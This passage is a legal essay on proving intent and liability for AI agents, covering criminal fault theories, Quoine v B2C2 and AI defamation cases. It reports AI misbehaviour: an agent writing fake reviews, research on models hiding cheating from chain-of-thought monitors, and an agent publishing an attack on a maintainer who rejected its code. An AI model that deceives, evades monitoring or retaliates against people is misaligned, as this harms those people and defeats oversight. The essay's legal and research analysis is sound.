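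These results depend on who builds the causal model. If an analyst draws an arrow straight from reviews to sales and leaves out what shoppers believe, the model doesn't include the deception, so nobody can use it to find that the agent intended to deceive. Halpern concedes that intention is "very much model dependent". In a trial, each side's expert would draw the diagram that suited them, and jurors would have to choose between diagrams with far less experience than they have in judging competing stories about human defendants.

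The definitions also assume that the agent has estimates and a score. I gave Isaac's agent both, but a language model has no written list of goals. Ward and colleagues admit that it is unclear how much such a model acts like an agent that reliably pursues the best outcome.

Some critics would add that intent requires planning, which many trained systems don't do. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, reply that people often act intentionally out of habit. They rely on the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account, in which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This account doesn't require deliberation, but it does require a belief, and it is harder to say what would count as one in a system that has only learned which action to take in which situation. The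 question is easier for agents that write out plans before acting.

### Judging the agent from outside

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law does not need to find intent in an AI program. In their view AI programs, at least those of 2024, do not have intentions as humans do, and a law that requires intent may give immunity to whoever uses them. They propose two substitutes. Courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where an offence or civil claim requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design and run the program should be held to a standard of reasonable care.

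Their main argument concerns why courts consider a person's state of mind. They think the best reasons are to protect liberty and to avoid deterring lawful conduct, as the Supreme Court explained for threats in *Counterman*. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. They also argue that nobody should have a lighter duty because they replaced a human employee with a machine.

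The presumption closely resembles the 1961 murder test, which was unfair to people who had not foreseen the harm and which Parliament later reversed. The presumption is not unfair to a program, but under Ayres and Balkin's scheme the accused is Isaac, who answers for the agent. He can lose his liberty, and he can be deterred from using lawful tools. Their argument is therefore convincing for compensation and fines, which is mostly what they discuss, but much weaker for prison. Convicting Isaac of fraud because he supervised his agent carelessly would treat carelessness as dishonesty.

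Ashton and Franklin raise a different problem. Some wrongs are defined by intent. Competition law often forbids a company from doing something to drive a rival out of business that it may do for other reasons. Asking whether a price cut was reasonable does not help much if the law forbids only price cuts made with that motive. Spoofing raises the same problem. Ayres and Balkin could reply that a court should infer the motive from the pattern, for example when a program cancels nearly every order on one side of the market just as it trades on the other. That is a sensible way to prove intent, but the law would still require it.

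*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) applies the outside view to what AI systems say and do. In American contract law, someone who makes an offer as a joke is bound by it if the other side could reasonably take it seriously. Since it is hard to define intent in terms of a network's internal numbers, Rane expects the question to be how a reasonable person could have interpreted the system's words. A reasonable shopper would think the kettle reviews came from customers, so Isaac could not excuse them by saying the agent meant them as creative writing.

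That test suits misleading statements, and England's nudification offence already uses a similar one to decide what a tool is for. It works less well for judging care, because jurors can imagine a reasonable driver but not a reasonable AI agent, such as a trading program, and two such agents may have nothing in common. Ryan Abbott, a law professor, has proposed holding humans and driverless cars to one standard. Ashton reports that this standard would rise as the cars improved, until human drivers were liable for almost any mistake. Fewer people would die on the roads, but in other fields the same rise might only put people out of work.

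### Looking for the programmer's mind

If software has no mind, a court can examine the state of mind of whoever wrote it. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, a contract dispute in Singapore. B2C2 traded on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price for its trading program to use when it had no market data. About nine months later, a fault at Quoine cut off the data, and B2C2's program sold at the fallback price, around 250 times the market rate, to customers whose positions Quoine's software was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

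Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) explained that one side's mistake about a term makes a contract void only if the other side actually knew of it, although a narrower rule based on fairness applies where the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades until they had happened.

The trial judge held that in cases about deterministic programs a court should consider the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the relevant part, according to SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* The appeal judges also considered his state of mind up to the moment of the contract, as WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains. They asked whether the programmer knew,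 or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. The majority found that he had not, so Quoine lost.

This rule suits B2C2's program because someone chose the fallback price and could say why. According to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, the court reasoned that such algorithms stay within limits the programmer set and generally do only what they were programmed to do.

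Nobody programmed Isaac's agent to write false reviews. Its developer trained a model on a vast amount of text and then rewarded useful behaviour, and the tendency to fake reviews emerged during training. No one wrote a "relevant part" that a judge could question them about. The developer's engineers had never heard of Isaac's kettles, and Isaac wrote only that he wanted more sales. A court following *Quoine* would find that none of these people intended to deceive, and would look no further.

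The word "deterministic" does not mark the right boundary either. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) defines a deterministic algorithm as one that always gives the same output for the same input and cannot develop its own responses. A trained model can meet the first half of that definition without meeting the second. An engineer can switch off the randomness, so that the model gives the same answer every time, and still not know what that answer will be until it appears. The programmer's state of mind was relevant in *Quoine* because he had foreseen the situation and decided what should happen in it.

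The longer period helps somewhat. If Isaac reads the reviews on Tuesday and leaves the agent running, his knowledge on Tuesday counts for any sale on Wednesday. Ashton reports the lawyer T. M. Yeo's suggestion that courts could treat a learning system as the programmer's agent, in the way an employee is an employer's agent. But that kind of agency normally requires the agent to agree to act for someone, so the analogy works only if the system can agree, which is part of what the analogy is supposed to establish. Lord Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, wanted judges to adapt the law to new programs "in a way which gives rise to the results that reason and justice" would suggest. That approach is attractive but hard to apply in advance.

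### Blaming, deterring and seeing through software

Some scholars would prosecute the software itself. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the Israeli criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy argued that criminal law's mental requirements are less demanding than people suppose. On his account, knowledge means receiving and processing facts, intent means having a purpose and acting on it, and a machine can do both. He also suggested equivalent punishments, with deletion corresponding to death and a period out of service to prison.

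The definitions above partly support Hallevy, since Isaac's agent did act in order to deceive shoppers. But a fault element also serves to identify people who deserve blame, and acting for a purpose isn't enough to deserve it. A fox stalking a hen has a purpose but isn't blameworthy. Deleting a program also doesn't deprive it of anything it is known to value.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch start from the idea that a guilty person shows insufficient regard for interests the law protects. As Ashton summarises the argument, software could show the same disregard if it has goals, gathers information, forms strategies, and breaches its legal duties despite having information about them. Punishing it might comfort victims and make owners more careful. Abbott and Sarch still conclude that legislators should first try smaller changes, such as new offences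 of negligence for the people responsible and wider civil liability. I find that persuasive, mainly because every benefit they list comes from how people react.

In *"Hard AI Crime"* (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor set blame aside and argue that an agent which weighs losses against gains can respond to a penalty whether or not it deserves one. Suppose Isaac's agent would gain 50 points from false reviews and 20 from an honest page. If it expects a 10% chance that someone detects the reviews, which would lose it 400 points, the reviews are worth 50 − 40 = 10 points, so it writes the honest page.

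But the agent can also respond by hiding. If it finds a way to halve the chance of detection, the reviews are worth 30 points and it posts them again. Human criminals do this too, but an agent may be able to try thousands of disguises. Somebody also has to build the penalty into the agent's training. Courts cannot do that directly, so in practice the law would have to deter the developer, who would then have to deter the agent.

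Legal personhood would at least provide a defendant. The European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not adopt it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood. Critics fear that developers would shift blame to a "person" that owns nothing and cannot go to prison. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that the law has recognised non-human persons, including corporations and Hindu idols, for two thousand years, but always through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

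Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, treat an AI's legal status and the attribution of intent to it as separate questions. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for one particular legal purpose, without making the AI a person for any other.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, work out a version of this in more detail. Corporate personhood often stops the law at the company, whereas their fiction is meant to let courts see through the software to the people behind it. They use three features of an AI system as evidence of human fault:

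- Its goals stand in for intent. They can be found in things a court can order a company to hand over, such as the reward function or the data used for fine-tuning.
- Its ability to predict stands in for foresight. A developer whose system logged a risk cannot say that nobody could have foreseen it.
- Its safety design stands in for the standard of care.

They would infer specific intent if a developer rewarded a system for getting round copyright protections, and recklessness or negligence from an instruction to maximise engagement at all costs. Isaac's instruction to "raise sales" is milder still, so their method would probably clear him of fraud. If the developer had fine-tuned the agent on successful fake-review campaigns, that data would be strong evidence against the developer.

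The proposal is most useful as a reason for investigators to look for documents like those. Its treatment of prediction goes too far, because Mukherjee and Chang would also count what a model absorbed in training as a kind of foresight, and they leave courts to work out the limits. A large language model is trained on text about nearly every crime, so its developer could not plead ignorance of any of them. Even with sensible limits, proof that a developer should have known is proof of negligence. It cannot supply the missing intent in an offence that requires it, which is the problem prosecutors faced after the 2026 intrusions at OpenAI and other companies.

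### What would count as evidence?

In an English murder trial that Ashton cites, the judge told jurors that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent. An investigator can try to look inside software, however, and there are three places to look.

The most obvious evidence of an AI agent's intent is what it wrote. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they act, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Whether a court could treat such a log as a confession depends on whether the writing reflects what causes the agent's behaviour.

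In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. When the hint was something a model should not have used, such as an answer obtained without permission, the figures fell to 20% and 29%. The researchers also trained models in settings where they could cheat for a higher score. The models learned to cheat in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

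A log that doesn't mention a forbidden hint is therefore weak evidence that the hint didn't drive the answer. Suppose investigators think it equally likely that the hint did or did not drive the answer, and the model's logs mention such hints in a quarter of the cases where they drive an answer and in none of the others. If the log doesn't mention the hint, the probability that the hint drove the answer falls only from 50% to about 43%.

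An incriminating reasoning log is stronger evidence than a clean one. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a second model look for cheating on programming tasks. It caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when they trained the first model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it kept cheating and stopped writing about it. A developer who penalises incriminating reasoning is, in effect, training the agent to hide evidence, even if no one meant to.

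How often a model's stated reasoning misleads also varies widely. Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and made up an argument each time. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, in 0.04%. That Claude model looks nearly perfect on this test but poor on another. All these models are old by now, and a court would need figures for the model in the case, on a task like the one it was doing.

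An investigator can also rerun the agent with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a human suspect. Under a test that Ward and colleagues base on their definition, an agent intended a result if it changes course once that result is guaranteed. They told GPT-4 that a user might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, and it told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When they added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin. They infer that it had intended to get the user to medical help. Similarly, an investigator could tell Isaac's agent that shoppers already believe the kettle switches itself off. If the agent then stops posting reviews, it had been posting them to deceive shoppers.

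The test can misfire, as their own example shows. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the added sentence led the model to recognize what the text was, or to put caution ahead of helpfulness. Investigators would need to try many differently worded variations on the exact version of the model that acted. Developers don't have to keep that version unless a court or statute requires it.

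Researchers have also begun to examine models' internal computations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the carry-the-one method taught in school. That description was false, and the researchers could tell only because they had examined the computation itself. But their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and explaining why a model posted false reviews is much harder than explaining how it did a sum.

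*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) comes closer to what a prosecutor would need. The researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, doing whatever it predicted would get high scores from the systems rating it, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the aim. The fourth could only talk to the model, as any customer can, and failed. A prosecutor without a court order to the developer would have only the fourth team's access.

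## What happens to civil claims that depend on a state of mind?

A victim can also sue. She has to show only that her account is more likely true than not, and most claims for damages require proof of carelessness at most. A few require more. The clearest example is American defamation law, which covers publishing false statements that damage someone's reputation.

Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public figure who sues for defamation in the United States has had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false, or had serious doubts about it and published it anyway. A private person must prove at least negligence, and one who proves only negligence must normally also show that the statement harmed her. A plaintiff who sues a newspaper can question the reporter and the editor about what they knew. But when a chatbot generates a false accusation,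 no employee wrote it, and often only the user has read it.

### A false statement that nobody wrote

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist found the mistake and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025, before the case reached a jury.

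Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026) gives three separate reasons why Walters's defamation claim failed. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was even negligent. He also had no damages, since he admitted under questioning that the output had not hurt him (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025).

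On fault, Walters argued in effect that a careful company would not release a system that makes up accusations. The court rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for every such mistake, however hard it had tried to prevent them. The court then reasoned that since OpenAI had not been negligent, it could not have acted with actual malice either.

Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the ruling as implying that a company that takes steps against such errors can never have actual malice. That would be too generous to companies, because a company can be careful about its system in general and still know that a particular statement is false. This distinction did not matter for Walters, who had never asked OpenAI for a correction, but it matters a great deal for people who complain before suing.

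### What a complaint changes

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says he told Google in December 2023 that its chatbot was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him until February 2024, when she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received his letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements, all generated between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google does not claim that the statements are true.

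On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) and rejected all of Google's objections, including that Starbuck had not alleged facts amounting to actual malice. Delaware judges ask at this stage only whether the claimant could conceivably win, so the ruling does not show that Starbuck is likely to win. Adams had not seen the letters and did not know which false statements they identified, if any.

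A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) suggested that Google might have had actual malice if it kept publishing the falsehoods after its executives and lawyers knew of them. The post rejected Starbuck's separate argument based on what Google's AI generated about itself, including an "admission" that it had shown false claims about him to 2,843,917 users. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls this way of proving actual malice "sensational". It is also weak, because a system that makes up a criminal record could just as easily have made up the admission.

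James Keene's case against Google shows why the subject of a complaint matters. Keene is an author whose time in prison, where he befriended a suspected serial killer, became a television series. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Keene says that he complained within days and that Google privately apologised. He alleges that in June 2026 an Overview again described him as serving a life sentence, and that others in July and September called him a gun dealer and a drug kingpin.

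If Keene can prove all this, Google's apology is strong evidence that it knew the claim about a life sentence was false by the time it reappeared. The apology is much weaker evidence about the gun-dealing claim, which nobody had complained of in 2025. Keene argues that Google had seventeen months to fix the problem and that doing too little amounts to reckless disregard. That is reasonable up to a point, because a company that knows its system confuses a man with a murderer has grounds to doubt the next answer about him. But actual malice requires that someone at Google did have such doubts, and grounds for them are not enough. In September 2026 a federal judge let part of the case proceed, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October.

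LTL LED, a Minnesota solar company seeking more than $100 million, may have an easier claim than Walters. If the court treats it as a private claimant, it will have to prove only negligence. Unlike Walters, it can also point to lost business. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that customers cancelled contracts after a Google tool generated a false statement about the company. The firm also describes a class action against xAI, in which the plaintiffs argue that Grok's sexualized pictures defame women by suggesting that they posed that way. That theory is weakest where Grok posted the picture directly under the user's request, since anyone who read the request knew that the woman had not posed.

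### Orders to stop in Germany

The American rule is unusually protective of publishers. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a barrister named Artemus Jones won £1,750 from an English newspaper that had described a fictional churchwarden of the same name as being in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The jury accepted that nobody at the paper had meant to refer to the barrister. English statutes have since added defences and a requirement of serious harm, but the claimant still does not have to prove fault.

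German courts can order a company to stop publishing a false statement without asking what anyone knew. In September 2025 the Hamburg regional court made such an order against xAI after Grok posted that Campact, a campaigning association, received much of its money from the federal government (LG Hamburg, 2025). Campact denied this, and xAI offered no evidence for it. The judges held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post, because xAI ran the account and had adopted the statement by presenting it there.

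In May 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to stop making most of the claims its AI Overview had made about two related publishing companies, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026). The companies had found that when someone typed one company's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview then answered "Ja" (yes) and described subscription traps and bogus invoices. Its first source was a law firm's article that did not mention either publisher.

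Google argued that it was only showing other people's information and had to act only once it learned of an obvious violation, as German law provides for ordinary search results. The judges disagreed because the Overview had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would therefore have had nobody to sue. Google also argued that users could check the links. The judges answered that a false headline is unlawful even if the article corrects it, and that the feature would be of little use if people had to check every answer.

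The court did not fully settle whether Google must be told about an error before it can be held liable. It thought such a rule worth considering, but Google had not checked the text against its sources even after the publishers complained in February. Google is contesting the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

Claimants can use the German rule without proving a state of mind only because it does not award money. A claimant who wants damages must prove intent or negligence, and a court can fine a company for breaching an order only if the company was at fault. But a company that has received the order can no longer claim ignorance.

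Suppose a chatbot falsely tells users that Julia, who runs a restaurant, has a conviction for fraud.

| Event | Damages in the US, if Julia is a public figure | Damages in the US, if she is a private person | German order to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim appears before she has complained | Fails | Succeeds if the company was careless and she lost business | Probably available |
| The same claim appears after she complains | May succeed if the staff responsible knew | Probably succeeds if she lost business | Available |
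| A different false claim appears after she complains | Doubtful | Easier than before, since the company had a warning | Probably available, but she needs a new order |

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project requires a human to be involved in every contribution, and he had set that task aside for beginners. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

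The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own machines. Its operator came forward anonymously and said they had set it up as a social experiment, to find and fix bugs in scientific software. They had told it to blog often and usually answered its messages with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. Afterwards they told the agent to be more professional and left it running for six days.

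A file that set the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

A defamation claim might fail before a court considered anyone's state of mind. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the post complained that Shambaugh had decided AI agents were not welcome and accused him of "gatekeeping". The first is close to true, and the second is an opinion, which American law protects. Shambaugh says the agent also made up facts, and his claim would have to rest on those.

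If a claim over the attack depended on a state of mind, the operator's would be the one that counted, because software cannot be a defendant and the operator had switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it. By his estimates, the chance that a human chose to publish is only 25%, so a claim that required proof of this would fail on the balance of probabilities, and proving actual malice requires even stronger evidence.

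A negligence claim would have a much better chance, and a volunteer with no public profile should only have to prove negligence. The operator gave an agent a blog, told it not to ask before replying, and barely supervised it while it ran on a personality file it could rewrite. The best defence is that nobody had heard of an agent doing this before, but later operators will find that harder to argue. The six days add little to a claim of actual malice, because American courts look at what the publisher knew at the time of publication. A blog post is normally published once, but a chatbot that repeats a false claim to another user publishes it again.

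Shambaugh could not have sued easily in any case, because he did not know who the operator was.

### Two laws that avoid the question

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through AB 316, has barred civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm, or that they could not have foreseen it.

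AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI acted on its own, but claimants must still prove their case. Under California's ordinary negligence rule, a claimant must show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused her injury. If California law applied to Shambaugh's case, the operator could not argue that the agent had acted alone, but could still argue that nobody would have expected a coding tool to attack a volunteer. AB 316 would not have helped Walters, because OpenAI won for lack of fault, not because ChatGPT had acted on its own. A public figure would also still have to prove actual malice, and a defendant could still respond that nobody involved knew the statement was false, because that disputes the claimant's proof rather than blaming the AI.

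The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would go further by treating AI systems as products. It would let people sue a developer for several kinds of harm, including injury to reputation and emotional distress. They could show that the developer designed the system carelessly, failed to give adequate warnings or broke an express promise about it. They could also show that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, in which case the developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care".

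None of this requires proof of what anyone knew about a particular statement. But even under strict liability for a defective design, the claimant must normally prove that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design. She would need an engineer to say, for example, that the system could have compared its accusations with its sources before showing them, which is much the same evidence as a negligence claim needs. She would also have to prove harm, so Walters would still have lost.

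The bill's drafters say it does not affect expressive speech, but courts may disagree when the harm comes from words. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to let a famous preacher avoid the actual malice rule by suing over emotional distress instead of libel. If courts treat a chatbot's answers as speech, a public figure probably could not avoid the rule by claiming that the chatbot is a defective product.

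The bill would also do little about a careless operator. Someone who merely uses a system would be liable only for intentionally misusing it or for changing it in a way its developer had not authorised or reasonably expected. OpenClaw's developers invite users to edit the personality file, so Rathbun's operator probably did neither. Shambaugh would have to sue OpenClaw's developers or the companies behind the models instead. If a developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach, the operator could be liable in its place.

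### Can civil law do most of the work?

The case for relying on civil law is strong. Negligence does not depend on what the defendant knew or wanted, so it matters less that no human wrote the output. The objections to imprisoning people for carelessness do not apply, and any damages go to the victim. A court can also order a company to stop before deciding who was to blame.

A weaker fault requirement works best against companies, which are easy to identify and able to pay. Many people who make harmful output are neither. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a claim costs £10,000 to bring and is worth £20,000. If the victim has a 70% chance of beating a company that will certainly pay, she can expect £14,000 before costs. If she has a 90% chance of beating a teenager who made a fake nude of her, but only a 20% chance of being paid if she wins, she can expect £3,600. Even a guaranteed win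 would raise that only to £4,000, which is less than the claim costs, so a weaker fault requirement is of little use against somebody without money.

A victim who does not know whom to sue is worse off still. She can ask a court to make a platform reveal who runs an account, but she has to pay for this and may get only a false name. Even the South Korean police, with far greater powers, often get no answer from foreign platforms. Some victims never learn that a fake exists, and those who sue repeat the accusation or draw attention to the picture.

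Unlike Starbuck and Keene, who have lawyers and an audience, Shambaugh had no budget for litigation and no named opponent, but he understood how AI agents worked and could answer the same day. He warns that the next thousand people will not be ready. He wants rules that identify AI agents, trace them to their owners, make operators liable and require platforms to enforce all of this. Operator liability is of little use until someone can find the operator, so identification and tracing need to come first.

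The AI LEAD Act would let the US and state attorneys general sue on victims' behalf, which partly answers the objection that victims cannot afford to sue. It would also require foreign developers to appoint a representative in the United States to receive legal papers.

Compulsory insurance could compensate victims when defendants cannot pay. British drivers must have insurance against claims by other people, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar scheme for AI agents would suit the Rathbun case, where the most likely fault was carelessness. It would suit fake nudes less well, because insurers do not normally cover harm that a customer causes on purpose. A fund could still pay the victim, but everyone who had bought insurance would bear the cost instead of the person who made the picture.
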